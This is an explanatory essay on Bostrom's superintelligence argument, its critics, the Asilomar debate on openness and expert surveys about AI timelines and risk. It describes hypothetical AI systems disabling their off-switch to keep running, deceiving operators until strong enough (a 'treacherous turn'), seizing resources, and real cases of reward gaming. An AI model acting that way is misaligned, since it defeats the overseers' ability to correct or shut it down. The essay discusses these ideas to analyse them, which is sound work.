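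## What Bostrom expected superintelligence to do, and who would control it

A machine that overtook people within a few months would be dangerous only if it did something harmful and nobody could stop it. In the middle chapters of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that both are likely unless people prepare well. The philosopher Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, summarizes Bostrom's conclusion as the claim that extinction is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. "Default" means what happens if nobody works out how to prevent it.

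Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog that worked through the book, traces this conclusion to three theses:

- The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate the world.
- Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
- Agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. This is instrumental convergence.

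Bostrom's best-known example combines these ideas. Suppose a superintelligence's only final goal is to make paperclips. It gathers metal and energy because they let it make more paperclips, and it protects itself because it can't make any if people switch it off. Once it has the power, it takes the Earth apart for materials. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, describes the issue with such machines as "not malice, but indifference".

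The three theses alone don't quite imply a catastrophe. A superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would also gather resources and protect itself, and most people might be glad that it did. Bostrom also needs the premise that the builders of the first superintelligence will probably fail to give it a goal they would be happy with. He expected them to fail because human values are complicated and nobody knew how to write them in code, whereas a goal like making paperclips is easy to specify. Avoiding this failure is the control problem, and he expected catastrophe only if people built a superintelligence before they solved it.

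### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Bostrom (2012) had already defended the orthogonality thesis in a journal article, with some caveats. He used "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at finding means to an end. The end can change without reducing this skill. For example, if a programmer reverses one sign in the code that scores positions in a chess program, the program will search for losing moves as thoroughly as it used to search for winning ones.

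Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think a wise enough mind would see what is right and act on it. Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence gives them some support, because it includes general wisdom. If wisdom involves caring about the right things, the paperclip machine isn't superintelligent. But it would still be good at physics and persuasion, which is all the rest of the argument requires, so Bostrom could drop wisdom from the definition without losing much.

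More importantly, the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Minds with terrible goals could exist, but engineers don't pick a mind at random from all the possible ones. Dog breeders have mostly produced friendly dogs, although unfriendly ones are possible. If Anyone Builds It argues that AI developers lack this control, because current training methods can produce a huge variety of final goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape. Unlike the orthogonality thesis, this claim is about training, so researchers can test it on existing machines.

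### Pinker's objection and Russell's coffee robot

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accepted something very like the orthogonality thesis and thought it was a reason not to worry. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that being smart is different from wanting something, and that people associate intelligence with a wish to dominate because natural selection happened to produce both in the same species. He thought a mind designed by engineers would have no such wish unless they put it there.

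Stuart Russell argued that a robot has a reason to keep running even if its only task is to fetch coffee, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In October 2019 he described a small decision problem of this kind during an argument on Facebook with Yann LeCun and others. For example, suppose the robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and there is a 1% chance that a person nearby will switch it off before it delivers the coffee. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. A robot that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch, even if the chance of being switched off is one in a million.

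LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a bare goal with no safeguards. The designer could, for example, take away 0.1 points for touching the switch. Disabling the switch would then earn 0.9 points, and the robot would leave it alone as long as the chance of a shutdown was below 10%. But the penalty has to be large enough and cover the right action. This one would not stop the robot from persuading the person to leave the room.

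Russell's example of the coffee robot refutes Pinker's claim that a machine would have to want power to seek it. LeCun was right that the example describes a badly designed machine. But it doesn't settle whether designers can foresee everything that a machine much cleverer than they are might do, which is still disputed.

Several groups have tried to prove instrumental convergence in general. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), shows that in simplified environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most possible goals keeps more options open. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, doubts that we can learn much from such results about the danger to humanity. One difficulty is that "most possible goals" includes many that nobody would train into a machine, much as the no free lunch theorem includes maps with their elevations shuffled.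 Another is that keeping options open falls far short of taking over the world.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Safety researchers at Asilomar were excited about a different way to design the coffee robot. Slate Star Codex describes the design as an AI that treats its rewards as information about a goal it only partly understands. Such an AI needn't resist being switched off, because the person doing it may know something about the goal that the AI doesn't.

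Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues had worked out a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person it serves and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Only the person knows which.

| What the robot does | Expected value to the person |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
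| Waits, and lets the person switch it off or not | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

Waiting is best because the person will stop the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working, although nobody has told it to value the switch.

The advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain that the action is good, since the person then has nothing to tell it. The robot might become certain for bad reasons, for instance because its designers gave it the wrong idea of how people's behaviour reveals their values. The advantage also shrinks if the person is a poor judge. According to Slate Star Codex, the researchers thought the idea was feasible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, from the ground up.

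Without such a solution, testing may not help much. *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence*, the abstract of a 2015 American Physical Society talk, points out that an agent with the wrong goal would have an incentive to deceive its operators, who would change the goal if they knew about it. Bostrom called the result a treacherous turn, in which the machine behaves well while it is weak, because that is the best way to be left running, and stops behaving well when it is strong enough.

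His theory is awkward to test by observing behaviour, because a safe machine and a patient dangerous one would both behave well. Testing it is still possible. A machine must be fairly sophisticated to keep up a deception, so researchers might expect to catch cruder attempts first. They might also find signs of deception in a machine's internal workings.

### Whether it would understand what people meant

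Pinker's second objection was that intelligence includes the ability to weigh conflicting aims and to work out what a speaker means in context. He argued that a machine that turned people into paperclips because someone had asked for paperclips would therefore be stupid rather than superintelligent.

Bostrom had considered in the book whether a machine would do what its programmers meant. If they give it the goal of making people happy, it might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. It may know that the programmers didn't mean this, but its goal is what they wrote in the code, and knowing what they meant doesn't give it a reason to care. Similarly, people who understand why sex evolved still use contraception.

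The obvious remedy is to make "do what we mean" the machine's goal. Bostrom liked such ideas, but in 2014 nobody knew how to give a machine that goal, and a machine without it would have no reason to adopt it later. Later developments have weakened this part of his argument the most. Today's chatbots usually understand instructions in ordinary language and do what the user had in mind, without anyone having had to define happiness in code.

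However, companies give a model its goals by training it as well as by telling it what they want. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The model might learn to do what people mean, or to do whatever scores well. These goals differ because the scoring is never perfect.

OpenAI's boat-racing program learned to score well by spinning in circles and ramming other boats, which nobody had wanted. The Fable model that set a speed record for training an image-recognition program also gamed the rules of its task. Neither case suggests a wish to dominate, so Pinker could accept both. But they give some support to the premise that builders may fail to give a machine the goal they intended, a premise the orthogonality thesis can't establish.

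### One agent or many services

Eric Drexler, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, thought the book started from a mistaken picture of AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he pointed out that AI developers build systems to do particular jobs. He expected them to continue until there was a service for every job, including developing new services. Together, he argued, these services could do anything Bostrom's superintelligence could, and AI could improve very quickly, without anyone building a single agent with plans of its own.

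Each service would have a definite task, a budget and a deadline. If a city wanted a new hospital, for example, several systems might propose designs, others might look for faults, and people would choose. A system that has an hour to check the wiring and then stops would have little to gain from seizing a power station. Drexler thought people could get most of the benefits without building dangerous agents, though he did not say such agents were impossible.

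The usual reply is that people will build agents anyway. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Demis Hassabis said that "powerful agentic systems are going to be built" because they will be more useful economically and scientifically. He was right, as companies now sell agents that work on their own for hours or days.

Drexler was still partly right. Most agents get a limited task, and companies often run many at once, with some checking others' work. But a few general models do nearly all the jobs, whereas Drexler had imagined separate specialised systems. If one of those models has a flawed goal, the agents acting as designer, fault-finder and wiring inspector may all share it.

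In Drexler's picture, no single machine is far ahead of the rest, which also bears on Bostrom's premise about decisive strategic advantage. That premise depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between rivals. If takeoff lasted days, a lead of a few months would be enough, but if it lasted many years, several projects would probably go through it together.

Even a long lead may not bring domination. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom answered that human leaders are held back by things such as scruples, caution and disagreement among themselves, and that a machine with a single goal might have none of these. Such a machine might also do much more with its lead than a country could with a bomb, such as run factories and design better machines.

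Bostrom didn't think that a balance among many AIs would necessarily protect people. In his 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he gave the example of the other human species that once shared the planet with *Homo sapiens*. Competition among the many modern humans did little to protect the Neanderthals.

### What success would be worth

People remember the book mostly for its warnings. The Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) quotes the passage where Bostrom compares humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". But he did not want people to give up on superintelligence, because he thought a good outcome would be extraordinarily good. In his paper on openness, he mentions extreme prosperity and very long lives.

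How much delay is acceptable depends on whose lives count. Bostrom notes that almost 1% of the people now alive die each year. If a safe superintelligence would end most of those deaths, somebody who cares only about people now alive should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. Somebody who gives equal weight to all future generations should accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom's own work leans towards the second view, but somebody who holds the first could take every premise of his argument seriously and still want superintelligence soon.

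### The talk at Asilomar

In the slides for his talk, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom answered the first of the programme's two questions, what is likely to follow human-level AI, with one word: "Superintelligence". He did not expect AI to stay at the human level for long, just as it had not in Go. The slides include Lee Sedol's comments on his match against AlphaGo. Lee had predicted that he would win "by a near landslide", but after the third game he said that he had felt powerless.

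His answer to the second question, about what to do now, was to solve intelligence (DeepMind's own slogan), solve scalable control, and solve the governance problem. The rest of the talk was about a conflict between control and governance. His example was openness, a policy that makes AI easier to govern fairly but can make it harder to control.

An AI developer can be open about things such as its code, scientific results, safety methods and plans. If everyone shares code and results, nobody gets far ahead. Bostrom put the gap between the leader and the nearest follower at perhaps a couple of years if developers share little and a few months if they share a lot. The gap would shrink to zero if they shared everything. One advantage of a small gap is that no small group can keep all the benefits to itself.

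A problem arises if safety takes extra time at the end. Bostrom imagines that the makers of a finished AI need another six months to design, build and test the controls. Others thought it would take longer. An appendix to the political scientist Allan Dafoe's slides *Governing the AI Revolution* quotes an unnamed person who thought safety was "not a hard problem if we have two years once we have the system", and almost impossible otherwise. The table shows the leader's position in each case when a rival catches up.

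| Leader's head start | Safety takes 6 extra months | Safety takes 24 extra months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months to spare | Nothing to spare |
| 3 months | 3 months short | 21 months short |
| None | 6 months short | 24 months short |

A leader who needs three more months for safety work can finish it and let a rival launch first, or launch without finishing it. If there are many rivals, at least one is likely to be careless. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being willing to launch an unsafe system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is willing is 10% with one rival, 41% with five, and 88% with twenty.

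The same reasoning applies if safety makes a system perform worse. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader with a long head start could use the safe AI for a while, but a leader in a close race would quickly fall behind by using it.

All of this assumes that some of the safety work has to wait until the AI is finished. Dafoe lists this as an unknown. Developers may be able to do the work while they build the AI, in which case a head start matters much less. It also assumes that a leader would use its extra time for safety, but a company 24 months ahead might start selling its AI instead. Russell later gave a reason to doubt this assumption in a talk called *AI: What If We Succeed?*, where he compared the expected profits to a magnet that pulls harder as developers get closer, making it increasingly hard to stop.

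### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In his talk, Bostrom gave another reason to worry about sharing, which he called the vulnerable world hypothesis. There may be some level of technology at which attack is so much easier than defence that any small group of competent people could destroy the world. If this is true after superintelligence, spreading the technology widely would be fatal even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

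He developed the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls so far have been white, for inventions that help people, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which would destroy the civilisation that drew it.

His main example is a history in which nuclear bombs turn out to be easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But before anyone had done the physics, no one could have ruled out that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would be enough. In that case, secrecy would have failed sooner or later because other physicists would have made the same discovery, and governments couldn't have got rid of all metal and glass. Some extortionist or nihilist would eventually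 have destroyed a city, and then others would have done the same.

The paper's definition is milder than the talk's. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of the world's economic output for more than a decade. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology such an event becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, the police can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone abhors, countries can't reliably solve their common problems, and some people would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

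He calls the hypothesis an open question and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That seems fair, since nobody arranged for physics to make nuclear bombs difficult to build. It is less clear how much should follow from such a possibility. Protection against every black ball would, according to the paper, require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, and a state with such powers could itself be a catastrophe.

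Kurzweil said on the panel that even a perfect AI would leave a political problem. According to Trustless Computing Association, he had a totalitarian government in mind. 33rd Square reports that he saw making AI ethical and making people ethical as the same problem.

### Openness for now

Bostrom ended the talk by recommending "openness for now", meaning that developers should keep publishing but prepare to work together later. The leading groups that trusted one another would coordinate or pool their research, and could keep results to themselves until sharing was safe. In return, they would credibly promise to share the benefits and the influence.

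Bostrom did not favor restricting research at once. If superintelligence was still far off, he argued, anything published in 2017 would have spread by the time it mattered, and openness helped science and the economy in the meantime. Some kinds of openness looked good to him at any stage, namely sharing safety methods and being open about one's goals. Outsiders may also judge safety better than insiders, because developers can deceive themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

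Bostrom himself pointed out a weakness in the plan. One of the main attractions of openness is that it reassures everyone else that the winner won't keep everything, but openness today can't provide that reassurance if developers can abandon it when it suits them. He hoped they would find other ways to give each other a stake in the result, such as owning shares in one another's companies.

Only part of the plan came about. The leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, but they haven't pooled their research. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it didn't disclose the model's size or how it had been trained, citing both competition and safety. Without pooling, this secrecy therefore did little to provide the calm final stage that Bostrom wanted, in which a leader would be able to slow down.

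### What others on the panel wanted

People who worried about AI safety disagreed about openness. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that many were afraid, with good reason, of letting a few people build AGI and decide its values. Elon Musk was one of them. When he helped found OpenAI in 2015, he said in an interview that Bostrom quotes that the best defence was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

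Musk repeated this at Asilomar. According to Big Think's transcript of the video, he attributed to Lord Acton the idea that "freedom consists of the distribution of power and despotism in its concentration". He expected the future to be good if anyone who wanted AI could have it and if people could communicate with it faster than by typing with their fingers, which he called "meat sticks". He wanted a direct link between the computer and the cortex, so that AI would become an extra layer of each person's mind. If everyone had one, he said, the result would probably be "more egalitarian than today".

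Musk's support for distributing AI widely is hard to reconcile with his August 2014 tweet, reproduced by Metz, which called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Few people think nuclear weapons would be safer if everyone had one. His position makes sense if a monopoly is the greater danger and defence can keep up with attack. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, defence can't keep up, and wide distribution is one of the worst policies available.

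Bostrom had also doubted in his book that a brain link would help much. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and the limit is how fast people can make sense of them. Musk was more concerned about output, since typing is slow. But a faster connection wouldn't make anyone think faster, so a person with an implant might still be slower than the AI they worked with.

According to the Trustless Computing Association's transcription of the panel, Bostrom said that the overall speed of AI progress would be hard to change because such large forces were behind it. He thought it more promising to make sure that whoever got there first had enough of a lead to go slowly for a few months.

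Hassabis, who ran one of the companies most likely to be in the lead, preferred an agreement among the leaders. Dafoe quotes his warning about a "harmful race to the finish" in which "safety gets cut", and his view that this would be especially hard to prevent once national governments were involved. Like a head start, an agreement would let a company stop without losing its place, because the others would stop too. It would also avoid leaving one company in charge. But each party would have to trust the others to keep to it, including those that weren't at Asilomar. Slate Star Codex notes that the attendees were nearly all American or European and had few contacts among AI researchers in China or Russia.

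Hassabis still holds this view. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (May 2026) reported that he was still calling for more international coordination. He now questions openness more directly. He told Axios that Google had published almost all of its innovations, which clearly speeds up progress, but asked how anyone would stop "bad actors" from using a general-purpose technology for harm. At Stanford he put the same question to people who favour open-source AI.

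Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0* later in 2017. According to the Future of Life Institute's page on the book, he discussed in an interview whether superhuman AI can and should be controlled, "and if so, by whom?" The book describes twelve possible futures. In one, a benevolent machine runs everything by strict rules and most people are content. In another, a superintelligence does nothing except prevent anyone from building a second one. In others, machines keep some people as zoo animals, get rid of humans, or replace them so gently that people think of the machines as their children. Four of the futures have no superintelligence, for example because a surveillance state has banned the research or because people have destroyed themselves first.

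People fully control a superintelligence in only one of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, which he called the "enslaved god". The machine's owners can use it to make everyone rich or to oppress everyone else. Tegmark thought the arrangement might be unstable, because the machine could escape or the wrong people could take control of it. He also worried that it would be cruel if the machine were conscious.

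## What experts forecast, and how the wording of questions changed their answers

Bostrom and his critics both claimed that AI researchers supported them, and most of the numbers they cited came from three surveys conducted between 2012 and 2016.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, partly for Bostrom's book, and report the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because it put some researchers off. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption and give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist.

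They also estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years. Finally, they divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last column of the table gives averages, and the other forecasts are medians.

| Group | Answered | 50% chance of the machine | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Existential catastrophe |
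|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

The figures in the bottom row depend heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences gave 42% of the answers, and they were the most confident that superintelligence would follow and the most afraid of it. The most-cited authors gave human-level AI a 50% chance by a date ten years later than the overall one, and they put the risk of catastrophe at less than half the overall figure.

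Some people refused on principle to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research for decades, wrote back that even drawing up such a questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that others like him had stayed silent, so they pressed 28 people who hadn't replied. Only three then responded, too few to show whether the others shared his view. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to find out what experts believed, not to make well-founded predictions.

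### Etzioni's one question

Oren Etzioni complained that Bostrom relied on surveys like this one, and then organised his own. According to AI Impacts, the main American association for AI research sent Etzioni's survey to 193 of its Fellows in March 2016, and 80 of them (41%) answered. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of those who answered, 7.5% chose "in the next 10-25 years", 67.5% "in more than 25 years" and 25% "never". Nobody expected it within 10 years.

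Etzioni's article appeared in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", but he had asked the Fellows only about timing. The headline also depends on the premise that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and so no threat. The Fellows had not said whether they agreed with that premise.

Stuart Russell considered superintelligence a threat, yet he had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. He and Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review that by Etzioni's reasoning, Russell did not believe in the threat, and neither did Bostrom, who thought the experts in his own survey had put too little probability on late dates. They added that by the same reasoning, people would dismiss the long-term risks of climate change.

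Etzioni's options also did not show how sure people were. A Fellow who saw a 45% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably choose "more than 25 years", and so would a Fellow who saw a 1% chance, though the first would have much more reason to worry.

Dafoe and Russell said that 75% of the experts expected superintelligence eventually, which is the sum of the three answers that give a time. They also claimed that Bostrom had asked the right people about harm. More than half of the most-cited authors who replied to him saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. This is relevant, but only 29 people in that group replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The answer "on balance bad" also covers much milder outcomes than extinction. In 2016 neither side had good evidence of how many AI researchers thought the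 technology dangerous.

In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said people should judge claims about risk by data. He did not answer the objection that his own data were not about risk.

### A larger survey

Better evidence came a few months later in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace and colleagues, 2017). Katja Grace of AI Impacts, Dafoe and three others contacted 1634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, so enthusiasts should have been less overrepresented than in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The study had support from Bostrom's institute in Oxford and the Future of Life Institute, among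 others.

"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" but gave it a much more demanding definition: "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The average of the individual forecasts was a 10% chance of this within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061.

The survey also covered the intelligence explosion. The median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after reaching human level, with the middle half of answers running from 1% to 25%. For explosive technological improvement worldwide in the same two years, the median was 20%, and the middle half ran from 5% to 50%. A typical researcher therefore thought a very fast takeoff was unlikely but gave it more than a negligible chance.

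The respondents' median probabilities for the long-run effect on humanity were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Each median was calculated separately, so they need not add up to 100%. Most respondents were hopeful, but at least half gave a probability of 5% or more to something like extinction. Asked about research on reducing the risks of AI, 48% wanted society to give it a higher priority and 12% wanted a lower one. The case for starting to worry therefore lacked universal support, but it was too widely accepted to be a fringe argument among AI scientists, which is what Etzioni called it in 2018.

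### Every task and every job

Grace and colleagues asked some randomly chosen respondents a version of the timing question that was about occupations instead of tasks. In this version, "full automation of labour" meant that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

Because a job consists of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Neither definition requires that anyone replace the workers. Respondents nevertheless predicted that full automation would come much later, and AI Impacts found the same gap when it repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in 2023.

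| Milestone | Survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2016 | 2025 | 2061 |
| Machines can do every job | 2016 | 2036 | 2138 |
| Machines can do every task | 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every job | 2023 | 2037 | 2116 |

The gap between the halfway dates was 77 years in 2016 and 69 years in 2023. Respondents were assigned questions at random, so the two groups can't have differed much in what they knew about AI. Perhaps people who read "every task" imagined a series of tests, while people who read "every occupation" thought of a particular nurse or judge and everything that person does in a week. In 2017, a newspaper could have cited the same survey to report that experts expected AI to overtake people within the lifetime of today's students, or that they didn't expect it until the next century.

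Grace and colleagues got even stranger answers when they asked how soon machines would be able to replace AI researchers, a job in which the respondents were experts. European respondents gave a 50% chance of this within 80 years, Asians within 109 and North Americans within 124. On these figures, machines would outdo people at everything several decades before they could do AI research. This order matters a great deal because an intelligence explosion requires machines that can do AI research.

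*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a recent review of the field, makes the 69-year gap look more reasonable than it is. It cites the gap as evidence of a wording effect. The 2023 survey's definition covered every task, but the review gives Müller and Bostrom's older definition, in which a machine only has to match a typical person in most professions. That milestone is easier than automating every job, so a long delay between the two would make sense.

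Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. In 2016, some respondents named the year by which an event had a 50% chance of happening, while others gave its probability within 10, 25 and 50 years. Both methods describe the same opinion, but the people who named years gave dates about 29% closer, which would turn a forecast of 45 years into 32. Grace and colleagues didn't know which method was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

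Turning survey answers into a headline date also involves choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves. Suppose half of a group is sure that human-level AI will come within 20 years, and the other half is sure that it will take more than 100. The average forecast reaches 50% after 20 years and stays there until year 100. Any year in between would be a correct "50% year" for the group, even though nobody in it expects human-level AI to arrive then.

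### Asking about danger

Wording also affects what researchers seem to think about risk. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on which version of the question they got. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea. The objection has some merit, because a person who has never thought about extinction may write 5% just to avoid claiming certainty, but a question that never mentions extinction is also biased.

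In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" They believe the number surveyed is a record. Existential threats were not the main answer. The team's article for Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and concludes that the survey "suggests not".

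This goes further than the answers support. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. People answer the open question with what comes to mind first, while the closed one asks them about extinction directly. Etzioni drew a similarly unsupported conclusion when he treated answers about when superintelligence would arrive as evidence of how dangerous it would be.

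Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey that asked about policy. More than half of the AI researchers who took part wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The 48% from 2016 measured support for more safety research, a much milder position, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that opinion barely moved.

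### No fire alarm

In *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that anyone waiting for the experts to agree would wait too long. The essay describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought that people in company hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish.

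A fire alarm removes that fear. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What’s a fire alarm for?*, he calls the alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it lets everyone know that it is "socially okay to react". He believed that no event before AGI itself would do this. There would be impressive advances, but each time respectable people would be able to say that AGI was still decades off.

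One of his two main reasons was that inventions often look distant even to the people about to make them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. Dafoe and Russell had used a similar example against Etzioni. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

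His other reason was that experts who are sure AGI is far away seldom say what they don't expect to see before then. He once asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them ventured an answer.

A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter replied that AI had the opposite problem, having been "ten years away for much longer than I have been alive". That is a fair answer to the stories about Wright and Rutherford, which show that experts can be far too pessimistic but not how often. Somebody could collect as many stories about experts who promised too much. But Yudkowsky's conclusion holds even if forecasts are unreliable in both directions, because a distant date would still not be a good reason to put off preparing. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his warning that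 people who wait for a clearer signal will do nothing "until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

In a 2020 article, summarised in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, Etzioni proposed some warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what "it" means in a sentence like the one about the ball and the Styrofoam table. Language models now pass such tests easily, and driverless taxis carry passengers, though with remote help. Neither development led experts to agree that AGI was close, which is roughly what Yudkowsky predicted.

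The surveys are slight evidence against his view. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. A year later, the date was 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, and it seems to have worked as a weak alarm, at least in making early dates respectable, though researchers still did not agree on a date.

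### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of the main forecasts from 2016. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so the fact that it didn't arrive doesn't show they were wrong. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 smaller milestones, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years, a period that has now ended.

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | What happened |
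|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot had managed it by then |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did it in 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Chatbots did it by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for students | 2050 | AI did it in 2025 |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | By 2026 AI was proving such theorems, mostly ones that people had posed |

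The respondents' forecasts were slightly too late for writing and programming, far too late for mathematics, and too early for laundry. Later surveys did no better on mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 researchers put the solution of a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. When AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, the median answer was about 2054. Less than two years later, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

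The writer Benjamin Todd gives the 2054 figure in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), a review of how well forecasters had done over 18 months. He draws largely on a panel to which he belongs. Every month, the panel surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting political events (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

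| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

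Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were well above the average. He says superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts came closer. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who took their six-month promises to mean 6 to 18 months would have forecast well.

The misses in the table may largely reflect one mistake. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. Anyone who did the same would have forecast too low on nearly every test. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

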